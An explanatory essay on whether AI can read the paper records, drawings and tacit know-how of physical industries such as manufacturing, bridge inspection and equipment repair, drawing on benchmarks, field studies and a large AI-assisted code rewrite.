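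By early September 2025, the regulator had received 16 applications and approved nine, and was still reviewing the rest. Common causes of delay included poor records of changes and as-built information that didn't match the installed systems or materials. The sample is small, and many of these projects may have started before their teams had adjusted to the rules. Still, developers had trouble producing good records even when they couldn't open their buildings without them.

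Making more of the building in a factory might also help. Bosché and colleagues thought their scanning method could work better on preassembled pipes and ducts, because crews would have less freedom to improvise. A fitter can't easily add two bends to a finished section. If it doesn't fit, someone has to order a new one, and the order will usually need a drawing.

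## Can AI read the paper and write the missing software?

AI may be able to digitise physical industries itself. The claim about these industries seems to depend on people having to do that before AI can do much in them. If a model can read a scanned log sheet, and a coding agent can write the program that puts the readings into a database, a factory with 30 years of paper in filing cabinets doesn't need a big IT project first. Low software penetration would then be a temporary problem that AI removes.

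AI can handle many paper records. Current models read clean printed pages well, and they have made it much cheaper to write software that connects systems. They are less reliable with handwriting and with drawings whose meaning depends on how the parts connect. Better reading and cheaper software don't help when the information on the page is wrong or was never filled in.

### From a scan to a table

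Optical character recognition, the older software for reading scans, identifies printed characters. To get data out of a form, a programmer also had to write a template specifying where each box was, and update it whenever someone redesigned the form. A multimodal model, which takes images as well as text, doesn't need a template. It divides the picture into small patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and processes these together with an instruction such as "list the time, pump and pressure in each row". It then writes the answer piece by piece, basing each piece on the image and the answer so far.

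The model can use context to work out that "brg repl" beside a pump number means "bearing replaced", but context can also lead it to write down a plausible number that isn't on the page. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 260 errors that a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, made on scanned cognitive tests. Misread numbers made up 35 percent of the errors, and invented numbers made up 14 percent. Illegible handwriting and poor scans together accounted for only about 8 percent, so neater forms would not have prevented most of the errors.

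Medical forms are the closest comparison for a factory's handwritten logs. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026) tested 17 models on maternity records. The best models got about 85 percent of entries exactly right on a typical form, but even the best one got 30 percent of the characters wrong in free text. In *WildHandBench* (2026), which mixes handwritten text, tables and formulas, the best of 18 models scored 72 percent. Log sheets should be easier to read than medical notes because they contain more digits and fewer sentences, although workers wearing gloves may write less legibly.

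### Drawings

In three studies from the second half of 2026, models found the items on technical drawings more reliably than they worked out how the items related to each other or how big they were. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used sheets from real bridge and tunnel projects. *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (Zhu, Duong and colleagues, 2026) used piping diagrams, which show how a plant's vessels, pumps, valves and instruments connect. *Handoff-H1* (2026) covers quantity takeoff, which is counting and measuring the materials that a set of building plans calls for.

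| Drawing | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges and tunnels (Zheng and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra answered 93–95% of questions about the sheets | It scored 60 out of 100 for putting redrawn lines on the right layers |
| Piping diagrams (Zhu and colleagues) | Gemini 3.0 Pro found 99.7–100% of equipment tags | It got 74–81% of the connections right |
| Building plans (*Handoff-H1*) | Claude Fable 5 found 77% of the main items | It measured 53% of its matched items to within 25% |

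The layers in the first row are groups of lines in a design file, such as all the reinforcing bars, that an engineer can select and edit together. A print doesn't show which layer a line belongs to. GPT-6 Astra redrew single pages almost line for line, but an engineer who opened the file to change the steel would find much of it on the wrong layers. When asked to adapt a sheet to new dimensions, the model got only 48 percent of the changed values right, and its overall score was lower than the old sheet would have earned unchanged.

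The piping percentages should be read with caution. In the best method, one copy of the model listed the tags on the diagram. A second copy, which never received the diagram, inferred the connections from the tags, a short description of the process and a document of general design rules. This worked better than having one copy read everything from the diagram, which got 60 to 67 percent of connections right even when it was also given the process description. But the second copy can only infer how such a plant is normally connected. If a maintenance worker had rerouted a pipe and someone had drawn the change in, this method would probably miss it. The test also covered only two diagrams. On the larger one, with 101 connections, 74 percent accuracy leaves about 26 for an engineer to find and correct.

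Models are improving quickly at reading drawings. In January 2026, *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko and Birhane, 2026) reported up to 95 percent accuracy on text in architectural drawings, but often only 40 to 55 percent on counting doors and windows. In October, *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 53 percent of questions about large engineering sheets. That figure is probably already out of date, because on the single-sheet questions set by Zheng and colleagues, the same model scored 72 percent and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 93 percent. Some of the weakness also comes from how people present the sheet to the model. When Li and colleagues added four enlarged sections to the full drawing, the average score of four models rose from 36 to 49 percent.

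Zheng and colleagues used clean plots straight from the design file, but old plant drawings can have stains and pencil notes that make them harder to read. A pencil note may be the only record that a pipe has moved, yet *Case Study* (2025), on digitising gas plants, warns that handwritten annotations and differences in drawing style can make symbol recognition less accurate.

Professional estimators scored 77.6 on the takeoff test, compared with 61.4 for the best general-purpose model. The paper promotes its own takeoff system, so the test may favor that system. Still, the estimators' score is a reminder that people also disagree about what a drawing requires, so a company should compare a model with the person who does the job now rather than with a perfect score.

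### Why easy pictures still cause trouble

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The researchers also grouped the questions into sets of four similar ones and asked how often a model would get all four right four times in a row. By that standard, the same five models averaged 86 percent.

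Errors in visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers across all 18 models. The most common mistakes were in judging a position, direction or path, and in counting, which are also skills that someone needs to follow a pipe across a diagram or read along the correct row of a log sheet. More computing time helped little on visual questions. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its consistency score rose only from 67 to 70 percent on these questions, compared with a rise from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following ones.

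These figures don't predict the error rate on a log sheet, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, and most of the pictures came from an image generator. The models also had no tools, so they couldn't zoom in. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did nearly as well on pictures as on the whole test, which suggests the weakness isn't permanent. For now, though, a company can't assume that a model that can diagnose a pump has read the pump's number correctly.

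### Five errors in 500 fields

If the sauce company scans a batch of log sheets with 500 fields, and a model reads each field correctly 99 percent of the time, the company should expect about five errors. If errors are independent, the chance of a perfect batch is below 1 percent, and raising it to 95 percent would require a model that misreads only about one field in 10,000. An accuracy of 99 percent is optimistic for handwriting. At the 85 percent reported for maternity forms, the batch would contain about 75 errors.

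Whether five errors matter depends on what the company does with the data. If the fields are temperatures and a manager wants the average, the errors hardly matter. Even if all five were 10 degrees too high, the average would rise by only a tenth of a degree.

A single error in a repair record can do real damage. The company has about eight pump failures a year. If the model reads "P104" as "P101" in the record of one failure, the training data will show a failure for a healthy pump and label the failing pump's vibration readings as normal. That one misread digit corrupts about an eighth of the year's failure examples. A misplaced decimal point in a relief valve's opening pressure could be dangerous, even if the model read the other 499 fields correctly.

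Simple rules can reject a sauce temperature of 710 °C or a pump number that doesn't exist, but they would accept P101 because that pump exists. The company could also have a second model read every sheet and send disagreements to a person. If the two models' errors were independent, they would disagree on about ten of the 500 fields and both misread the same field only once in 10,000 fields.

The errors are probably not independent, because Kelly and colleagues found that different models tend to fail on the same question. In one set of four spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models got the same puzzle wrong at least once. Having one model read the sheet several times has a similar weakness, because about half of the inconsistency in the study came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts.

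People's time is better spent checking the fields where an error would be serious. There are so few repair entries that a mechanic could compare them all with the scan in a few minutes and skip the temperatures. Someone has to know which fields to check, but that takes much less work than typing in the whole archive.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Once a model has turned the log sheets into a table, someone still has to write software that connects the table to the data historian, the batch records and the work orders. Coding agents have made writing this software much faster and cheaper.

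*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one of the large software rewrites of 2026. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. Sumner used Claude, Anthropic's model, to move Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude translated all 1,448 files. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for reasons it might fail. The job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in computing at list prices.

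Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. By that estimate, the AI rewrite was about thirty times faster, and if each engineer cost $200,000, it cut the cost by a bit more than two thirds. Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells the model and owns Bun, and the estimate of three engineers is a guess. Willison did find an unreleased version of Bun inside a copy of Anthropic's coding tool, which supports Sumner's account that the tool already runs on the rewrite.

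Bun's team would never have done the rewrite by hand, because it would have meant a year without improvements for users. Many factories have much smaller jobs that they put off for the same reason. In Automation World's *AI Is 'Lowering The Barrier' To Software-Driven Automation*, the design technician Janvi Saddi describes workflow problems that are worth fixing but too small to justify a major software project. One was a data export that took several minutes each time until a small program cut it to seconds.

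At the sauce company, a coding agent could write the program that links the historian's tag "P104_VT2" to the asset number in the business system. It could also propose the matches by looking for a pump that stopped on the day a repair was booked. A mechanic could confirm all 40 matches in an afternoon. This kind of integration only reads data, so a mistake would produce a bad report but wouldn't cause a spill.

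### What a million tests were for

Sumner's agents worked so fast largely because they could check their own work. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, each of which runs some code and compares the result with the right answer. The tests were in a different language from the program, so they worked on both the old version and the new one. When a test failed, an agent read the error, changed the code and ran the test again. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner accepted the new version only when every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

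Even then, 19 known faults got through. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside a certain kind of internal check, while Rust removes the equivalent check from the finished program, along with any useful work a programmer put inside it.

Several technicians may have altered the program that controls a 25-year-old production line, and the person who understood the changes may have retired. A coding agent could probably translate the program in an hour and explain each line, but it may not be able to find out whether a strange two-second delay is a mistake or prevents a valve from slamming shut. The plant probably has no test suite to check this, and nobody will let an agent repeatedly crash the real line to find out.

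Engineers could record what the old program does for a few months and require the new one to do the same. That would test normal production well, but it wouldn't cover the program's response to a burst pipe if no pipe burst during those months, and that response matters most. A simulator could create the emergency, but someone would have to know the plant well enough to simulate it accurately. Specialists at Southwest faced a milder version of this problem when they had to check the requirements that AI had extracted from the old leave system.

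### Wrong records and locked controllers

A model can read a page perfectly and still be wrong about the plant, because the page itself may be wrong. The office drawing from the earlier example shows a straight pipe where the fitter put two bends, and a model that reads the drawing more accurately will still miss them. An operator who forgets the 2 a.m. reading may fill it in at the end of the shift by copying the midnight one. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026), a position paper about AI in manufacturing companies, warns that written knowledge can differ greatly from what people do. The paper gives no error rates, and a typical plant probably doesn't know its own error rate.

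AI can help find such errors because it can compare far more records than a person would. It could notice that the 2 a.m. pressures always equal the midnight ones, or that the historian shows a pump running while the log shows it under repair. But the comparison can only show that one of the records is wrong, and someone usually has to go and look at the pump to find out which.

Access to control systems is a separate problem that cheaper code does little to solve. An agent may write a good program for slowing a pump, but the company still has to let the program send commands to the controller. The equipment vendor may hold the password or refuse to honour the warranty if someone else changes the settings. The network may be closed to outside software for the security reasons that CISA describes. Installing the program may also mean stopping production. Companies can solve these problems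 through contracts, safety reviews and planned shutdowns, but each of these takes longer than 11 days.

### How much of the limit is left?

If a careful outsider with unlimited time could answer a question from a company's files alone, AI can already answer it cheaply or probably will soon. Those files include much of what people mean when they call an industry undigitised: printed manuals, typed reports, old spreadsheets, incompatible formats and unconnected systems. The need to digitise such material first is no longer a strong reason for slow adoption, though a company has to budget for checking the results.

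If nobody wrote a fact down, better reading won't recover it. Offices have this problem too. In *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that organisations now often have a working but rather generic AI system and lack the context to make it good at their own work. Some of that context exists only as professional judgement. Their cases come from education, health care and finance.

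AI has therefore weakened the first of the four premises, that a system needs inputs a machine can read, much more than the other three. A photographed page of print now nearly meets that requirement. The second premise, about examples and outcomes, still depends on what people chose to record. AI's ability to read paper should therefore help some physical industries much more than others. A drug maker with a signed paper record for every batch could catch up quickly, while a small builder who never kept records has nothing to scan.

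## What do experienced inspectors and technicians know that their reports leave out?

Inspection reports usually contain a list of defects, some photographs and a rating. They leave out most of the reasoning behind these, such as why the inspector looked in one place rather than another, or decided that a strange noise didn't matter. Some of that reasoning reflects real skill, but inspectors also disagree a lot about the same object, and a model trained on their reports learns their errors along with their judgement.

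### From a rust stain to a rating

Suppose an inspector has one morning to check a steel road bridge. There isn't time to examine every weld closely, so the inspector starts below a joint in the road surface, where a rust stain suggests water has been dripping onto the end of a beam. The report would probably contain only part of what follows.

| Step | What the inspector does | What the report contains |
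|---|---|---|
| Deciding where to look | Follows the rust stain to the end of the beam | Nothing, unless there is a defect there |
| Getting access | Goes up in a lift and scrapes dirt off a weld | Perhaps a note that the team used a lift |
| Sensing | Shines a torch along the weld, feels for a ridge, taps the concrete and listens | Photographs, and the position and size of any damage |
| Judging | Decides that a dark line is cracked paint and not cracked steel | A rating, but seldom the reason for it |
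| Choosing what to do | Asks for the joint to be sealed before winter | A recommendation |

Inspectors carry cameras, so they record what they see more than anything else, and very little of what they hear, feel or smell. For example, crews check a concrete deck for delamination, where the concrete has split into layers below the surface, by dragging a chain across it and listening for a hollow sound. They draw the damaged area on a plan but don't record the sound.

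A report also doesn't show how carefully the inspector looked. In the Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), observers watched inspectors do a close inspection of a steel bridge. About 40 percent of the inspectors gave many of the critical welded connections only a cursory look. Their reports would list no cracks there, and neither would the report of someone who had checked each weld with a flashlight and found none.

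Old reports are a problem as training data because their photographs come only from places where an inspector chose to point a camera. A model trained on them gets no examples of an inspector choosing where to look. Drones and walking robots can carry cameras to awkward places, but someone still has to tell them where to go, unless they photograph everything.

### Forty-nine inspectors and seven bridges

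The US Federal Highway Administration ran its study because nobody had tested bridge inspection comprehensively since national standards took effect in 1971. It recruited 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies and gave them all the same tools and instructions for ten tasks on seven bridges.

In six routine inspections, the inspectors rated the main parts of each bridge on the national scale from 0 to 9. Each part received four or five different ratings on average, and one received six. The researchers estimated that 68 percent of ratings would fall within one point of the average and 95 percent within two. With that much spread, two inspectors rating the same part independently would differ by two points or more at least a quarter of the time. The inspectors also avoided both ends of the scale and gave mostly fives, sixes and sevens, so bridges in good condition scored too low and bridges in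 poor condition scored too high.

The inspectors also collected different evidence. On one task they took about seven photographs each, but only four views appeared in more than half of their sets. When asked to describe a bridge that crossed at an angle, fewer than 10 percent of the inspectors mentioned the angle, which is a basic fact about the structure.

Inspectors did worse on the closer inspections. They made more than 300 checks of welded details that contained small signs of cracking, and correctly reported the cracking 12 times. All 12 reports came from seven of the 44 people who completed the task. On another bridge, 22 teams surveyed a deck that was about 19 percent delaminated. Only five teams came within five percentage points of that figure according to the full report, or six according to a Federal Highway Administration summary. The deck task was somewhat unfair, because the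 teams couldn't mark the surface as they went and had to draw their maps on unlined paper.

The study is 25 years old, and training may have improved since. But the inspectors knew observers were watching, so ordinary inspections at the time may have been less careful. In a later test, *Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Fatigue Cracking*, inspectors carried out 30 hands-on inspections of bridge specimens with known cracks. The number of cracks they found varied with their experience and training, but also with the temperature and how long they took.

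Both studies suggest that skill and circumstance matter. In the 2001 study, inspectors who found small defects on one bridge tended to find them on another, which wouldn't happen if detection were pure luck. But the ratings also varied with the inspector's eyesight, fear of traffic and sense of being rushed, and with the light and wind. If an inspector rates a beam 5 on a windy day beside fast traffic, the rating may reflect 20 years of experience or a wish to leave quickly.

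### What a model learns from the ratings

Bridge inspection provides plenty of examples to learn from, unlike pump failures, which were hard to predict because examples were scarce. New York inspects its roughly 17,000 highway bridges at least every two years, and inspectors rate up to 47 structural elements on each, according to Agrawal, who has studied the state's records. That could produce around 400,000 ratings a year, but each rating is only one team's opinion.

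If inspectors' errors were random, a model trained on enough ratings could average them out and be more consistent than any one inspector. The deck survey partly supports this. Areas that at least one team marked as delaminated covered 69 percent of the deck. Areas that five or more teams marked covered 21 percent, which was close to the true figure, and were mostly in the right places. But the researchers could choose five as the cut-off because they already knew the true figure, and a cut-off of three would have given 40 percent. A state also normally sends one team to each bridge, so it has nothing to average for that bridge.

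Averaging doesn't remove errors that most inspectors share. A model trained on the weld inspections would learn that small cracks are sound metal, because about 96 percent of the labels would mark them as sound. If its developers also tested it against those labels, a model that never reported a crack would agree with the inspectors 96 percent of the time.

Some of the disagreement came from unwritten conventions. Several teams in the deck survey drew a rectangle around each hollow area, while others traced its outline and so reported much less damage. A model trained on both kinds of map would learn this difference in method as a difference between bridges. The choice of method is relational tacit knowledge, and specifying it on the form would remove the problem.

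Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, measured how much bad labels harm factory inspection systems. They trained detectors on photographs of good parts, then replaced some with photographs of defective parts, as if an inspector had passed them by mistake. With 16 percent of the training photographs wrong, the best detector's score fell from 89.2 to 84.7, and a weaker one's fell from 80.4 to 68.8. A good detector can apparently tolerate a fair number of mistakes, at least when they are scattered at random and the test labels are correct. A factory that relies on its inspectors to label both the training and test photographs wouldn't find out how much accuracy it had lost.

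To keep the model from copying the inspectors' errors, a company could cut some of the welds open or test them with ultrasound, and train the model on those results instead, but the company would have to pay for each weld tested.

### Curated photographs and real production lines

Camera-based inspection is one of the oldest uses of AI in factories, and it looks almost solved on popular test sets. As with the pump sounds, developers usually train a detector only on good examples. Its score is the percentage of the time it rates a defective part as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing scores 50. MVTec AD is a set of photos that researchers took of objects under controlled conditions, after damaging many of them on purpose. The best detectors score above 99.9 on it.

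Baitieva and colleagues at the car-parts maker Valeo and the chipmaker Intel ran eight detectors on harder image collections. One of these, VAD, contains 5,000 images of a single product with more than 20 kinds of defect from real production. The best detector scored 88.0. GLASS, one of several detectors with near-perfect results on MVTec AD, scored 79.2.

A detector that scores 88 can still leave most of the inspection to people. A factory loses far more by letting defective parts reach customers than by rechecking good ones. Baitieva and colleagues therefore asked what share of good parts a detector could clear if it let through only 2 percent of bad parts. On VAD, the best result was about 28 percent, so people would still have to look at nearly three quarters of the good parts.

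To see how detectors cope with drift, the same researchers altered photographs with blur, noise, shadows and shifts in colour and perspective. They also used photographs of jet-engine blades taken with real changes in background, lighting and camera angle.

| Detector | Altered photographs: score before and after | Engine blades: score without and with real changes |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6 → 74.4 | 71.9 → 70.3 |
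| RD4AD | 90.7 → 48.6 | 80.7 → 77.0 |
| GLASS | 86.3 → 55.9 | 72.7 → 55.6 |

*SPARC* (2026) reports that PatchCore scores 99.1 on MVTec AD and 71.0 on the engine blades, but warns that the two collections differ in difficulty as well as setting. In the table, PatchCore scores only 71.9 on the blades even without the changes in conditions, so most of its gap probably comes from harder pictures. The change in conditions clearly matters a lot for GLASS, however.

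The clearest evidence comes from changing the photographic conditions within one collection. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) covers errors such as a missing component. Darkening some test photographs and zooming out on others lowered the scores of detectors that learn from good examples by between 9.7 and 34.1 points. These detectors often flagged a darker picture as defective even though every part was correct. *SuperAD* (2025) describes a successor to MVTec AD that shows each product under at least four lighting conditions. Mixing those conditions cut one detector's score for locating defects by 51.1 percent.

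Real production lines usually drift gradually, but *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) points out that existing tests simulate sudden switches. An experienced inspector adjusts to a slightly duller batch of steel without thinking about it, and probably wouldn't mention it in a report.

### Describing a defect and deciding whether there is one

Models that combine vision and language have already learned what scratches and cracks generally look like, so they may need less training on each product. *AD-Copilot* (2026) presents an inspection model of this kind that matched human experts at classifying defects and beat them at describing defects, but did worse than they did at deciding whether a part was defective and at locating the defect.

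*InspectorGPT* (2026) shows the same weakness. Its model correctly answered 88 percent of questions about defects, but only 74 percent of questions about whether a defect was present. Two rival inspection models were better at describing defects than the general-purpose model they were built on, but worse at deciding whether there was one. Describing damage is also the part of an inspector's work that reports record best.

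How well general AI models identify defects depends on what they are inspecting. In *Can Large Multimodal Models Inspect Buildings?* (2026), general models outlined building defects about as well as systems trained specially for it, but if a model misread the type of damage at the start, the mistake affected later steps. *Multi-Modal Agents for Power Distribution Defect Detection* (2026) found that general models correctly identified less than 10 percent of detailed defects in power equipment. Giving them written descriptions of similar cases helped considerably. Models allowed to plan an inspection themselves often invented things to inspect.

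AI models have difficulty deciding where to look, even within one picture. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) set tasks such as counting separate regions, which require a viewer to scan the image systematically. Three people averaged 96.1 percent, while the best of six leading models scored 10.6 percent, though newer models may do much better. An inspector under a bridge has to scan several hundred metres of steel in the same systematic way.

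### Ten thousand welds

Defective welds, like failing pumps, can be so rare that false alarms outnumber correct ones. If 1 percent of a fabricator's 10,000 welds are defective, a detector that catches 95 percent of the defective welds and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones will raise 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective welds | 95 | 5 | 100 |
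| Sound welds | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16 percent, are real. The detector is still useful, because people can concentrate on 590 welds instead of 10,000. Among the welds it cleared, about one in 1,900 is defective, compared with one in 100 before screening.

How much this helps depends on how the 590 are checked. Ultrasonic testing should find most of the 95 defective ones, but an inspector who just looks at them again could find far fewer. Inspectors in the bridge study missed about 96 percent of small weld cracks, so an inspector may not see a crack that the detector correctly flagged.

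Cutting false alarms helps more than catching the last few defects. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of sound welds instead of 5 percent, it would raise about 50 false alarms, and two thirds of all its alarms would be real. But a detector that worked as well on welds as the best one did on VAD would be nearly useless here, because it would have to flag about 7,200 sound welds to miss only two of the 100 defective ones.

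### A cold cup of coffee

Inspectors look for problems that may not exist, while repair technicians know that something is wrong but have to work out what, usually from clues that fit several faults. If an espresso machine makes cold coffee because its boiler isn't heating, the heating element may have failed or the thermostat may be stuck off. A technician can tell which by measuring the voltage at the element. If there is voltage, the thermostat is working and the element is broken.

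In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026) tested this kind of reasoning on a simulated espresso machine. The machine could have any of nine faults, and language models could read eight sensors. After each wrong guess, a model could take an action, such as refilling the tank, and then another reading. The best of 12 models identified the fault on the first try 61.1 percent of the time. The most efficient model needed fewer than two attempts on average, while random guessing without repeats would take an average of five.

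The hardest fault was scale in the pipes, which took the models more than four attempts on average. Scale narrows the pipe, so less water flows and the cup comes up short, but several other faults can have the same effect. In such cases, technicians choose the test that would rule out the most possibilities and keep in mind which faults are common. A good technician may also ask when the owner last descaled the machine.

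The simulation makes the job easier by giving a clean reading from every sensor, but it leaves out the sound of the pump, the smell of a burnt wire and the white crust on the spout. The work order will probably record only "descaled machine", not the possibilities the technician ruled out.

### Do AI assistants speed up repairs?

The strongest evidence comes from *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for diagnosing broken AI computers in Google's data centres, each with more than 100 replaceable parts. The computer first runs a long series of tests on itself. A model then combines the results with a map of how the parts connect, so faults in two neighbouring chips, for example, can point to a shared cable. A technician reseats or replaces the part the model identifies, and the computer runs the tests again.

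Google randomly assigned machines to the new system or the old one, which used hundreds of rules that engineers had written by hand. The new system cut average repair time by 16.1 percent on Google's own chips, across 2,567 repairs. On Nvidia chips, the reduction was 18.3 percent, but with only 225 repairs, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 33 percent. The trial compared two kinds of software, so it doesn't show how much faster technicians work with software than without it. Difficult cases still go to expert technicians.

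Data centres are also unusually easy places for this. The equipment logs its condition in detail, many machines are identical, and a test shows within hours whether a repair worked. Even so, Wen and colleagues had trouble with their labels, because when a technician reseats several parts at once and the machine recovers, nobody knows which part was at fault. They got round this partly by training the model to predict which repairs succeed, which the company records even when nobody knows the cause.

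Truck maintenance is closer to ordinary field service. Harris and Yellen (2024), in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, studied several hundred technicians at a large American fleet that introduced AI breakdown alerts in 2020. The technicians already had all the data behind the alerts, but a truck produces about 4,000 sensor readings a day and each technician looks after 30 to 60 trucks. An alert raised the chance of an engine repair that week by 18 percentage points, from a usual rate of about 10 percent.

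But the rates of repairs and breakdowns did not change significantly after the fleet introduced the alerts. Harris and Yellen think that rising repair costs hid the benefit. When they modelled the technicians' decisions with costs held constant, the alerts saved $240 to $480 per truck per year. Managers had bought the system to catch breakdowns, but most of the saving came from repairs that technicians could safely skip because there was no alert. The result is plausible, but it depends on the model, and the before-and-after comparison spans the pandemic.

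*SPINE* (2026) shows which faults an assistant is likely to help with. It compared an AI agent with human operators on faults planted in a robot set-up. The agent resolved every fault, while the people resolved 76 percent, and its runs took 30 percent less time on average. People also resolved every fault that was purely in the hardware, so the agent's advantage in faults resolved came entirely from cases that involved software, such as a wrong camera setting.

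Companies that sell these tools report larger gains. The software company Aquant, using 600,000 service records, reported that AI tools reduced repair times by 39 percent and raised the share of jobs that technicians fixed on the first visit, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Businesses that adopt such tools may differ from those that don't, so this is much weaker evidence than Google's trial. BCG says that experienced technicians at a European rail operator became 20 percent more efficient within a month of using smart glasses that showed them procedures and connected them to remote experts. Newer technicians gained nearly 30 percent. BCG built the system, and some of the gain may have come from the remote experts.

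Beginners would plausibly gain more, since an assistant can supply some of what they haven't yet learned. In ServiceMag's *Christopher Stanton on What 'Reshaped, Not Replaced' Really Means for the Trades*, Stanton suggests that AI could give newer technicians the right material just before a task, but calls the idea speculative. Experienced workers may benefit in a different way, because their expertise includes knowing what to photograph when they ask an assistant for help. KRDO, a Colorado news station, reports that tradespeople send ChatGPT photographs of a broken water heater and get a list of likely fixes, and that some of the older ones have learned to ask it the right questions.

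### Who signs?

Someone usually has to take responsibility for an inspection, whatever equipment they used. The Federal Highway Administration's *Highway Bridge Inspection* (2001) explains that Congress requires the states to inspect and rate every highway bridge on a public road. Federal rules also require a qualified team leader to be at the bridge during the inspection. In American aviation, an authorised person has to sign the maintenance record to formally approve the aircraft's return to service.

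An inspector who signs a report is accountable for the decision. If a weld fails after the inspector carelessly passed it, the inspector may lose their licence and the employer may have to pay damages. A model has no licence to lose, and although its developer could agree to pay for its mistakes, the developer would probably charge a lot to insure a bridge based on photographs that someone else took.

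An inspector who overrules the detector's alarm and turns out to be wrong will have to explain the written record of that warning in court. Retesting the weld is safer for the inspector, even when it wastes money. With 495 false alarms in every 10,000 welds, a cautious inspector's retests could use up much of the saving.

But the person who signs doesn't always have to do the inspection. In the Federal Highway Administration's survey, 60 percent of the states that replied said a licensed engineer was on site for fewer than 40 percent of inspections. The engineers responsible for the results therefore often rely on what other people saw, and could in principle rely on a camera in the same way. Whether the detector saves the fabricator work depends on what the rules let an inspector sign for. If the inspector must personally examine every weld, the detector adds 590 alarms to the existing work.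 If the inspector may sign for the 9,410 welds that the detector cleared, perhaps after checking a random sample, most of the work disappears.

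## Can unwritten knowledge be captured, and who has reason to share it?

Companies can capture a lot of unwritten knowledge, but the right method depends on why nobody wrote it down. Asking workers may be enough for knowledge they could easily explain. For skill they can't explain, the company needs a record of what they did and what happened next. Most of these methods require the workers' cooperation, and experiments suggest that people become less willing to share what they know when they expect AI to use it.

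Written procedures often don't describe the work as people do it. *Designing a Co-creation System for the Development of Work-process-related Learning Material* describes a plant owned by an international health care company, where operations managers compared the documented steps with what production workers did and found that many didn't match. Employees had also written down solutions to particular problems, but in a form their colleagues couldn't use.

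### Turning interviews into rules

The oldest method is to interview an expert and turn the answers into rules for a program called an expert system. Early examples include Dendral, for chemistry, and MYCIN, for medicine (Kernan Freire, He and colleagues, 2024, *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing*). Businesses widely adopted expert systems in the 1980s.

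To capture unwritten knowledge, an interviewer draws it out of the expert, states it clearly enough for other people to follow, and then puts it in a form that software can apply. If a mechanic says that a knocking sauce pump "usually" has a worn bearing, the interviewer has to find out how loud the knock must be, at what speed, and what else could cause it. The finished rule might be to recommend a bearing inspection if vibration is above a certain level, the pump is running below half speed and the sauce is thin.

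Ten yes-or-no conditions of this sort can combine in 1,024 ways. One rule can cover many combinations, but somebody has to check that no two rules conflict in any of them, and check again when the factory buys a different pump or changes the recipe. Researchers call this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, and Kernan Freire, He and colleagues say it often held such systems back.

A bigger budget would have helped only up to a point. As Polanyi argued, experts don't attend to the cues they rely on, so a mechanic may sincerely give the textbook reason for a diagnosis that came from something else. Interviews work best for relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words but haven't. They capture only part of a group's shared standards. The mechanic can say that the plant usually lets a noisy pump run until the weekend, but probably can't list every case in which colleagues would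 object.

Rules still work where a company can afford to maintain them. Google's data centres used hundreds of handwritten rules to diagnose faults before the newer system described earlier. A company can also leave the knowledge in ordinary language instead of turning it into rules. The copier company Xerox did this with Eureka, an online collection of reports in which service engineers described machine problems for each other. Xerox involved the engineers in the design and had the reports checked. Kernan Freire, He and colleagues repeat earlier reports that the project saved the company $100 million.

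Eureka's readers were engineers, who could work out what a vague report meant. Older language software was much worse at this. When IBM's Watson was used to suggest cancer treatments, it struggled with the jargon, shorthand and subjective comments in doctors' notes. Current language models handle such text far better, so companies no longer have to choose between writing formal rules and leaving all the interpretation to people.

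### An assistant for moulding machines

An injection moulding machine forces molten plastic into a mould. Operators inspect the parts and adjust speeds and pressures, because the right settings vary with the weather, the machine and the plastic. In *IM-Chat*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant they built for this work at a Korean university. They write that veteran operators are retiring, few newcomers are joining, and many companies have cut staff or replaced experts with less experienced people to save money.

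The team interviewed moulding experts and combined their advice with standard troubleshooting charts and technical books to make a table. It shows which settings to raise or lower for each defect, and which to try first. A language model can look things up in this table, in a 227-page machine manual or on the internet.

The table gives the direction of a change but not the exact settings, so the researchers trained a separate model to generate those. They trained it on production records that included the temperature and humidity in the factory and at the machine, the settings, and whether the parts were good. When an operator enters the current conditions, the model generates 64 candidate sets of ten settings, and another model picks the set most likely to produce a good part. IM-Chat may therefore reproduce adjustments that experienced operators make on a humid day, even if none of them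 could explain how they choose the numbers.

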